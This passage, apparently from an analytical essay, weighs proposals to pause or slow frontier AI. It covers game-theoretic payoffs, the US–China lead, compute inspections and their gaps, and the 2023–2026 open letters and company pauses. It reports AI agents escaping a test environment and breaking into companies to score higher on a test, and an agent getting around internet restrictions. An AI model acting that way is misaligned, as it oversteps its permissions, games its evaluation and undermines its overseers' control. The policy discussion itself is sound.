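Stopping is better when 10*p* > 1 + *p*, so *p* must be more than 1/9, or about 11%. In general, the confidence needed is

*p*\* = (both race − stop alone) ÷ [(both stop − race alone) + (both race − stop alone)]

Katzke and Futerman conclude that even very imperfect inspections could sustain cooperation, because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. But the confidence A needs is low here mainly because racing alone is worth so little. If it were worth 9 instead of 2, A would need to be 50% confident, even though stopping together would still be ten times as good as racing together.

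The philosopher Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, gives an example in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that shows what the payoffs depend on. In it, each country expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. To turn this into a game, let extinction be worth 0 to each country and a future it leads be worth 100. To each country, a future that neither leads is worth the average of 100 and the value of a future its rival leads. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

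| Value of a future led by the rival | Both stop | Race alone | Both race | Stop alone | Confidence needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 81 | 50 | 41 | 32 | 23% |
| 40 | 63 | 50 | 33 | 16 | 57% |
| 20 | 54 | 50 | 29 | 8 | 84% |
| 0 | 45 | 50 | 25 | 0 | racing is always better |

The risk of extinction is the same in every row, but the rows differ in how much each side fears a world run by the other. With enough fear, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. On these numbers, an American who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction should race, while one who thinks it would be unpleasant but tolerable should stop if she has even modest confidence that Beijing would stop too.

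Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result in a more elaborate model, which has not yet been peer-reviewed. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and ask how bad the catastrophe must be before a state prefers to stop. The two states are most tempted to race when they are almost level. If one is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it. Stopping becomes more attractive if winning brings a smaller advantage, or if nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible.

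In all these models, governments act on what they believe about the danger. Carlsmith points out that a government that thinks the risk is imaginary would race no matter what its rival did, and would not want an agreement. He also warns against assuming that the other side will race, because a rival that hears this assumption has a good reason to race.

#### How far behind China is

In August 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that American companies were four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and that China would take about a year to catch up if America halted. Catching up would take longer than the lead because Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms, and they would soon run out of new things to copy. Scher and colleagues estimated that it would take only around six months.

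The share of Chinese progress that comes from copying could explain the difference. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that starts six months behind and gets 81% of its progress from copying needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. One that keeps pace entirely through its own research needs six months, and one with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4. *Agreements Have a Clock* derives the 81% from the AI Futures Project's figures, so it isn't independent evidence for the longer estimate.

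If America's lead is about a year, it could pause alone for several months and still restart in time. AI Futures Project gives other reasons to pause. China might follow, and the experience would help in designing an international agreement. American companies are also poorly protected against spies, so if they race, China may steal their best models soon after they finish them. Using a pause to improve their security could even lengthen their lead.

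A national slowdown can backfire if it slows the leader at the wrong time. *Agreements Have a Clock* simulates a leading country slowing down while a rival races. If both countries race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 80%, because the model starts from a pessimistic scenario in which the leader's own development carries a 75% chance. If the leader pauses for a year to work on safety, the chance falls to 29%. If it instead caps its monthly risk, the chance rises to 97%. The cap has little effect early on and slows the leader most at the end, when the rival can draw level and both countries have very dangerous systems. A rule that gives 5% of computing power to capability research and 25% to safety from the start lowers the risk to 41%.

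These results assume that the first country to finish can prevent a catastrophe in the other. They also conflict with the advice of AI Futures Project, which wants developers to go slowest near the end, when more capable AI could help most with safety research. That advice seems sensible if the rival has slowed down too, but risky if it hasn't.

There is much less evidence about what the Chinese government wants. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* argues that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. That counts against the assumption that Beijing is determined to win one, but a government can race without announcing it. Alibaba's plan shows that at least one large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, but it is not government policy. Neither the paper's claim nor Alibaba's plan is good evidence of whether Beijing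 would accept a treaty. Washington and Beijing have an official dialogue on AI, and the American think tank IFP recommends using it to prepare ways for each side to check the other's compliance.

#### A company that stops alone

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways for a company to stop alone. It can "burn a lead", using up its advantage to spend more time on safety without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race. A company three months ahead can burn at most three months. One that drops out can spend more on safety research and publish the results, but it has no control over what its rivals build. It may still have good reason to stop, for instance because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, even if somebody else might.

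### What inspectors could check

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement works only if each side can detect cheating in time to respond. Inspectors would have to confirm that known data centres do only what their owners declare, and find undeclared chips.

According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is concentrated in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. These figures come from people promoting the plan, so they may be optimistic.

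Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors at a declared site could measure electricity use, heat and network traffic. Inspectors could also limit how quickly chips exchange data. Large-scale training needs very fast connections between many chips, so slower connections could let a company serve customers while preventing it from training a new frontier model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global "Compute Pause Button" that would restrict access to computing power to prevent dangerous training.

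Researchers disagree about how easily hidden data centres could be detected. Katzke and Futerman think a secret superintelligence project would need so much construction that other countries would easily see it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* describes rogue data centres as hard to detect and recommends tracking the chips themselves. Tracking chips seems safer than relying on spotting the sites, because a hidden site is useless without chips.

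| What inspectors check | What they could learn | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | who makes, buys and keeps them | smuggled chips, and chips that fall outside the definition of an AI chip |
| Large data centres | whether owners have declared them and use them as agreed | many small sites that train one model together |
| Electricity, heat and network traffic | whether activity looks like training or serving customers | what a model is learning |
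| Research | what companies publish and whistleblowers report | new algorithms that people keep to themselves |

Even 1% of the world's computing power would be worth hiding, because if the total doubles every six months, 1% of it equals everything that existed about 40 months earlier. Plan A argues that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That is reassuring during a slowdown but much less so during a halt, because even a slow covert project can overtake open ones that have stopped.

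Inspections can also reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections good enough to catch cheating often expose other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman hope to avoid this by keeping frontier training off military computers and limiting a treaty to projects that might lead to superintelligence. But companies use the same kinds of chips to train frontier models and serve ordinary customers, so inspectors would probably still see many commercial secrets.

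Inspections can deter cheating even if they would miss most of it. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above, a 32% chance of discovery in time is enough. A country that cheats then gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if its rival finds out and resumes the race, which averages about 2.5, no better than complying. A treaty can therefore deter a government that weighs these odds but still offer poor protection against a reckless one, which would have a 68% chance of getting away with cheating.

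Deterrence also gets harder as chips accumulate. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to overtake the leader. After a year of growth in computing power it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, so inspectors must detect cheating sooner. On the example's assumptions, the inspections needed to deter cheating become too expensive for both countries after about 19 months. At half the cost they remain worthwhile for nearly 32 months, and at double the cost the agreement could never start. If both countries also did the same amount of safety research, the limit would rise to about 25 months.

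The exact dates mean little, because many of the inputs are illustrative. But the reason for the deadline is sound, and it would apply to Plan A's five-year freeze. A treaty that stopped the stock of chips from growing would remove the cause of the deadline and much of the overhang.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

The objection that a pause would threaten freedom has these premises:

1. To enforce a lasting pause, somebody must know who has powerful chips and what they do with them.
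2. As algorithms improve, less powerful hardware becomes dangerous, so the enforcers must watch more and more people.
3. Whoever watches them, and decides who may build advanced AI, gains a great deal of power.

Therefore a lasting pause endangers freedom.

The second premise is the most worrying. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today. If better algorithms cut the number of chips needed by two-thirds each year, training it would take about 41 chips after five years and a single chip within nine. A treaty could slow this by restricting research, as Scher and colleagues propose, but the enforcers would then have to monitor scientists as well as data centres.

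Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that Plan A's rules resemble America's existing rules for drugs such as Xanax and Adderall. The factories that make these drugs and the pharmacies that buy them must register with the government and accept inspections. This means more paperwork for some businesses, but not total surveillance. The comparison works for rules that apply only to chip factories and large data centres. But a commenter on the blog points out that Plan A also considers further restrictions if consumers start buying much more computing power, and those could reach into people's homes.

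Another commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* points out that governments have mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a world dictatorship. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks global controls must lead to tyranny. But nuclear inspectors have not had to keep widening their search, as AI inspectors might, because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall by two-thirds every year. The worry about tyranny is therefore a much stronger objection to a pause of several decades than to one of a few years.

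Even without mass surveillance, a pause could put a few people in charge of AI. This is one of Carlsmith's main worries about international restraint. For researchers to study advanced models during a pause, somebody has to keep the models and decide who may use them. Somebody also has to decide when development can resume. A government could use that authority to favour one company or keep the best models for its own army and police.

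An unrestrained race concentrates power too. Katzke and Futerman start from the assumption behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. If America won a race meant to protect democracy from China, it might lose its own democracy, because the few people who controlled the superintelligence would also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens and could more easily carry out a coup. They would probably have built it quickly and in secret, without public oversight.

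This reply does not work against someone who rejects the assumption that superintelligence would let China dominate America, but that person has less reason to fear a pause that lets China catch up. The reply also does not prove that a pause would concentrate power less than a race would. But lawmakers can define an inspector's powers before granting them and set a date for them to expire, whereas nobody has a reliable way to limit the powers of whoever wins a race to superintelligence.

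A pause by one company gives no regulator new powers. A national pause needs auditors inside that country's AI companies, but not foreign inspectors. Even an international agreement can do without a single world regulator. In Plan A, each country regulates its own companies and the others check that it does. AI Futures Project also proposes making AI research public. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this idea because people could learn which research is dangerous and stop doing it. Openness would also make it harder for a government or company to gain power in secret. But if the agreement collapsed, everyone would have the improved algorithms, including groups that could never have developed them.

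The choice of rule also matters. AI Futures Project thinks the ideal system would cap each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, as judged by outside assessors. It admits that a malicious government could abuse this system more easily than a rule on how companies divide their computing power, because nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. A rule on computing power applies equally to every company, so favouritism is easier to spot. A country that slows down while a rival races has another reason to prefer this cruder rule, because the risk cap made catastrophe more likely in the simulation.

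## Proposals to slow AI and the answers they received, 2023 to 2026

Researchers designed most of the treaties and caps discussed so far, and few voters have heard of them. The proposals that made headlines were shorter and left more out. Between 2023 and 2026, these came first from scientists outside the leading companies, then from those companies' employees, and then from the head of one of them.

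### The six-month letter

The open letter of March 2023 called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. About 30,000 people signed it, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *Debate series should we push for a pause on the development*. Elon Musk, who now runs the AI company SpaceXAI, also signed.

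No leading laboratory paused. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, still thinks the request made little sense at the time, and asks what anyone would have done with the extra months. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to make later models safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

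This is a good reason to doubt that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers much, but a weaker reason to think that governments would have wasted the time. Training inspectors and drafting laws takes years, regardless of what current models can do. Three years later, employees of the leading companies wrote that the world still lacked the tools to set a common pace for AI development.

The letter did get people arguing about pauses. Later in 2023, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that they could not agree on what "pause" meant, whether it was possible or whether it would help. They came closer to agreeing on what success would look like. Governments would ban models trained with more computation than a set limit, such as the amount used for GPT-4, and would either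 leave smaller models alone or regulate them roughly as America regulates medicines.

### A prohibition on superintelligence

The October 2025 statement had no time limit. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", not to be lifted before there was a broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, described it in *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. They included five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and the right.

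A year later, in November 2026, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him adding that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. But his belief that companies can build AI safely assumes what the signatories dispute, and the confidence of one company's head does not meet their demand for a consensus among scientists.

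Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently. The bill is stricter than the 2025 statement, which would let development resume once scientists and the public were satisfied. If the bill passed, supporters of superintelligence would have to persuade Congress to repeal the law.

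### Stopping data-centre construction

In 2026 Sanders also joined Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, in proposing a moratorium on building data centres in the United States until national safeguards were in place. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that by mid-July the push for a moratorium was "going mainstream" among House Democrats.

The proposal is easier to enforce than a limit on training, because anyone can see a building site. It also appeals to people whose objections to data centres have little to do with AI. Residents have some power over data centres that they lack over AI research, because a data centre needs land, electricity and usually a permit from a local authority, whereas a company can start training a model without asking for permission.

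But a construction moratorium is a crude way to control frontier AI. Companies could keep training models in their existing data centres, although the proposal would also restrict exports of AI chips, even to American allies, making it harder to build new data centres abroad. The condition for ending the moratorium is also strange, because only Congress can enact national safeguards, and a Congress willing to pass the moratorium could pass the safeguards instead. A defender could answer that AI companies now have little reason to want a safeguards law, and that the moratorium would give them a reason.

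### The incidents of 2026 and the employees' letter

The companies' position changed in the spring and summer of 2026. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades. In June, the company became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide. It warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, a process called recursive self-improvement.

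On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment. According to Axios, they broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. At the end of the month, Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic admitted that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

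A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stressed that these tools were for use only if a slowdown became necessary.

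*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, counts 546 signatures from Anthropic (about 10% of employees), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind (about 2%). The percentages are based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording.

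The Decoder points out that the signatories disagree. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks developers must coordinate to slow down if humanity is to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll wants governments to be able to impose an indefinite ban at short notice. A third OpenAI signatory, who writes as viemccoy, opposes stopping and promised to fight any pause that threatened to last forever. All three could sign because the letter called only for preparation.

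Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the letter progress but thought it far too mild. He wrote that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was 2–20% or 90%. Instead of talk of buying time, he wanted an option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but he thought the word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures. He was probably right, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many of these employees would support an actual slowdown.

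Some politicians went further than the letter. In September the legislators behind what they called the three strongest state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together immediately. They wrote in their own letter (New York State Assembly, 2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that it might prevent a joint pause. Amodei has asked for a waiver. Altman replied that companies don't need to wait for one before they start reassuring the public. Each company can admit outside inspectors without its rivals' agreement, but a shared limit on training speed might need a waiver.

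### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

While they waited for a common scheme, the two companies paused parts of their own work.

| Company | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | two weeks | the Hugging Face incident and the next model's possible skill at cyberattack |
| Anthropic, August | outside cybersecurity tests and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | several weeks | to improve security and alignment |
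| OpenAI, September | training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days | an agent in training got around its internet restrictions |
| Anthropic, November | the start of training for its next frontier model | at least six weeks | to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment |
| Anthropic, November | general release of new frontier models | until it can detect misuse better | misuse by customers |

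Anthropic described its August pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's explanation of the September pause, while Associated Press instead linked that pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

According to Amodei, Anthropic's training delay is the only one that did not follow an embarrassing incident. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that dozens of technical employees have already moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others will follow. These transfers matter because a delay makes AI safer only if people use the time for safety work.

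Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Meanwhile, Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

A company can evidently pause on its own for a few weeks despite the competition. But OpenAI and Anthropic both kept competing, and neither has shown that a company could pause for a year without falling behind.

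### Amodei's essays and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Its central demand was "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He wanted this partly because AI had, he wrote, been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The Hugging Face incident also suggested to him that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He argued that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

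Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that its employees have, so that they could check its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei insisted that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

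#### The industry

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon declared their support, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also backed the evaluators but did not want a handful of organisations to control AI, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety concerns. One firm's voluntary delay doesn't make an industry-wide rule unnecessary, because the rule would cover companies that are less careful.

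Other critics suspected Amodei of seeking an advantage. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would protect Anthropic from new competitors. It adds that METR, the research group Amodei suggests as an evaluator, is partly funded by an organisation co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

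Whether slowing down is wise does not depend on Amodei's motives, but they are a good reason to let someone else choose the evaluators and write the rules. The charge that he wants to crush small companies is weaker, since rules for frontier models would not affect a start-up that builds applications on top of them. The rules would mainly burden a company trying to join the frontier, which must already spend enormous sums on chips.

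#### Washington and Beijing

Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* responds by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. If Stigler is right, Amodei's request for regulation may be less surprising than Trump thinks, and less admirable.

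Trump's main objection was that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman replied indirectly, saying Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. That reading has some basis, because Amodei also wants the United States to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China and to stop people in China from remotely using data centres elsewhere. These measures could lengthen America's lead, giving it time to slow down, but they also make it harder to persuade Beijing that the third step is an offer of cooperation.

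On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced that the two governments had agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, according to Axios. Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and neither it nor the dialogue requires anyone to slow down.

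Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that one company breaking its voluntary promises could endanger the public. On 30 November he proposed that Congress pass binding rules.

#### A speed limit

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for American law. Companies would assess the risks of training and internal use as well as public release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. Capabilities could not pass certain thresholds unless safeguards had also improved. He also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to help build its successors.

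The waiting period limits how many generations of models can be built in a year. If each generation has to wait before it helps to build the next, a 60-day wait allows at most about six generations a year and a 90-day wait about four, however quickly the AI works. According to InfoCom, Anthropic plans to try its own 14-day wait, which would allow 26. The wait doesn't limit how large an advance each generation can make, so the thresholds would have to catch any single advance that was too large.

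Safety advocates thought even this too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Amodei has to believe careful management can make the risks acceptably small, because otherwise he could not justify building superintelligence. Amodei does write that the danger depends heavily on the choices of AI developers, but good choices may not be enough if nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. Business critics objected from the opposite side. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written pages about making AI behave but nothing about doing the same for regulators.

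### How the two sides argue

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, mocked opponents of an AI pause in a short dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. A supporter says that America should negotiate a joint pause with China, with inspections on both sides. The opponent replies that America cannot pause unilaterally, because China would win. The supporter explains that he means a joint pause and suggests better objections, such as that China might refuse or cheat, or that the world might lose the benefits of AI. The opponent ignores these and keeps denouncing a unilateral pause until somebody switches off his microphone.

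The supporter objects that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and he has good evidence. PauseAI, which he calls the biggest activist group in the area, says it mainly wants an international pause enforced by a treaty that China must sign. David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a round of protests for a pause, proposed that company leaders agree to a conditional pause first, then America and China, then everyone else.

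Several readers called the dialogue a straw man. Others replied that prominent opponents do argue like this, and one named the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks. The most serious answer in the comments on Astral Codex Ten was that if America asked for a joint pause and China refused, supporters would have to choose between pausing anyway and carrying on. The commenter suspected that they would pause anyway, since some of them say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence.

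That suspicion is reasonable. A person who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it has nothing to gain from America building it first. She should prefer even a unilateral American pause to a race, because China might still build it, but probably later. Her opponent thinks that a careful American company might succeed and that Chinese control would be a disaster, so for him the same pause gives up the best chance of a good outcome. They can discuss treaties for hours without finding this disagreement, because it is about what America should do if negotiations fail.

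Alexander's supporter also exaggerates. The AI Futures Project has given reasons for America to pause alone for several months, and some of the best-known proposals are for American laws that would take effect whatever China did.

| Proposal | Who would have to slow down or stop |
|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | every AI laboratory, with governments stepping in if the laboratories refused |
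| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | everyone, though it names no enforcer |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium, 2026 | builders of data centres in the United States, and builders elsewhere who rely on AI chips exported from America |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | nobody yet |
| Amodei's first essay, September 2026 | companies in democratic countries, then other countries if they agree |
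| Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 | developers subject to American law |
| PauseAI's treaty | every country that signs, including China |

The objection that a slowdown would not wait for China's agreement is accurate for Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium, although its limits on chip exports could slow other countries too. The objection misreads PauseAI's treaty, which would wait for that agreement. Journalists and politicians often call all of these proposals "slowing AI", so people can apply an objection to the wrong proposal without noticing.

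A conditional pause like Krueger's would answer the commenter. Congress could pass a law that took effect only after China had adopted an equivalent one and inspectors had begun work in both countries. Opponents who still objected would need an argument that did not depend on America stopping alone. Supporters who rejected the condition would confirm the opponent's suspicion.

One commenter expects both governments to agree to weak inspections on purpose, because each would want to cheat. AI development would then continue in secret military programmes, leaving safety researchers to study old public models. Another replied that even a dishonest treaty would remove the commercial motive for the race and slow it considerably. Both could be right, since a slower race between secret programmes might still be more dangerous than a faster one in public. The first commenter's objection is therefore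 much better than the one Alexander mocks.

The New Indian Express raises a related problem for Amodei's scheme. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because other countries could not reliably detect those from a distance. A limit on recursive self-improvement may also be hard to check, since a data centre training its own successor looks from outside like one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, but the Chinese government would have to give them access.

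### What public opposition changed

Polls found large majorities in favour of slower AI development in 2023 and again in early 2026, but neither result led a major developer to stop training. The companies changed their behaviour sharply in the summer of 2026 while public opinion stayed roughly steady, so public opinion cannot explain the timing of the change.

The incidents explain the shift towards slowing AI much better than public opposition does. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face breach as a reason for its August pause, and Altman said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* describes the same change of mood among researchers, who had sounded optimistic about alignment only a few weeks earlier. Amodei's September essay bases its argument on the breach and the acceleration of AI research. It mentions the public mainly as a beneficiary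 that would have more time to deliberate.

Companies do not always give their real reasons, and a firm about to sell shares would rather say that it takes safety seriously than that people dislike its products. But what the companies did during the pauses also suggests that public anger was not the main cause. Voters worry most about jobs, and many object to data centres, so a company trying to appease them would presumably have offered something on one or the other. Instead, the companies worked on security and alignment, and OpenAI kept expanding its data centres.

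Employees probably had more influence than voters, though their influence is hard to separate from their employers' wishes. A commenter on thezvi wrote that staff letters work best when they pressure management, as OpenAI's employees did when they demanded Altman's return. "Pacing the Frontier" was instead addressed to Washington, and management at two of the companies supported it. Individual employees could still embarrass their employers. Alberto credits the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, with bringing safety concerns to a wide audience shortly before Amodei's essay appeared.

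Public opposition has had a clearer effect on politicians. It gave Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez an audience for their moratorium, and helps to explain why the idea spread among Democrats who had shown little interest in superintelligence. Axios noted in July that AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres led the campaign for a slowdown before senior people in the industry took it up. Residents fighting nearby data centres and scientists worried about extinction wanted different things, but together they made it normal for American politicians to talk about restraining AI.

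In November 2026 the Democrats won the midterm elections, perhaps helped by the backlash against data centres. The election had not changed federal policy by early December, and the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. Amodei was still asking Congress for binding rules, while Trump had argued for lighter ones, warning that China could catch up.

Its members will face pressure from both sides. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a law that seriously slowed the industry could reduce the savings of many people who want it slowed. A politician who promised slower AI would have to decide how large a loss those voters would forgive.

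## Whether AGI is inevitable

If AGI were inevitable, a politician who promised to slow AI would be promising the impossible. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, makes the case for inevitability in *The future of AI is already written*, which compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. It argues that banning some technologies and pursuing others will "only delay the inevitable", and that roughly the same technologies will appear in roughly the same order. This is a strong form of technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own path and society has to adapt.

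People who call AGI inevitable can mean at least three things:

1. AGI is technically possible, so somebody will eventually know how to build it.
2. Competition guarantees that somebody will build it.
3. No institution could stop it, even if most people wanted it stopped.

The claim that AGI is possible is the easiest to accept. Brains are physical and produce general intelligence, so it would be odd if no machine could. However, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites a survey published in March 2025 in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. AI has improved a great deal since then, so they might answer differently today. The question was also about only one route to AGI, and there may be others.

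But people never build most of what is possible. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, gives an example in his Verfassungsblog essay *Paths Untaken* (2022). Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, planned one about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built.

Competition doesn't make AGI inevitable either. During the covid pandemic, drug companies raced to produce vaccines, and they could have tested them faster by deliberately infecting volunteers. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, this might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Nobody ran such a trial until regulators had approved several vaccines on the usual evidence. A company that defied the regulator could have lost its reputation and perhaps its business. No regulator has that kind of power over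 both American and Chinese AI companies, which is the best reason to expect competition to produce AGI, but governments could change that by treaty.

Whether any institution could stop AGI depends on chips, inspectors and governments. The laws of physics and the existence of rivals don't settle the question, and neither do forecasts. Someone who gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2040 may be predicting that nobody will seriously try to prevent it.

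### Eventually, soon and in this form

Suppose that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. It is then almost certain to arrive eventually, after an average wait of ten years. Now suppose that governments restrict AI and cut the yearly chance to 2%. AGI is still almost certain to arrive eventually, but the average wait is 50 years, and the chance that it arrives within a decade falls from 65% to 18%. AGI is equally inevitable in both cases, but many fewer people alive today would live to see it under the restrictions.

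Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that people who worry about AI often treat a temporary delay as if it were no delay at all, which she calls a bad mental habit. Heart surgery only delays death, but patients still want it. The same reasoning also weakens the case for speed, because a delay too short to make anyone safer is probably too short to cause many deaths.

Technologies can also arrive late when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but according to Grace, nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930, about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses. Grace infers that economic forces drive technology less strongly than people think. That may be true in general, but AGI has wealthy companies competing to develop it, and penicillin did not.

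In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, the economist Matt Clancy thinks that if history ran again, major technologies would probably still appear sooner or later, because inventors everywhere face the same laws of nature. He also thinks that early accidents have lasting effects, since a method that gets ahead attracts money and talent and then gets further ahead. Policy can therefore greatly influence the timing, order and details of new technologies.

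AI itself may be an example. Maas suggests that early investment in a rival approach, which programmed computers with explicit rules, may have delayed today's neural networks by decades. A world that had restricted general-purpose agents early might have put its money into narrow systems for medicine or engineering. It might still have built AGI eventually, but with more experience of AI and perhaps with different owners. *Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to Mechanize, argues that people can choose which kinds of technology to develop first. Both Mechanize and Drago, who co-founded an AI company, have a business interest in the answer.

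### If one company stops

A more modest argument appeals to people who work on AI:

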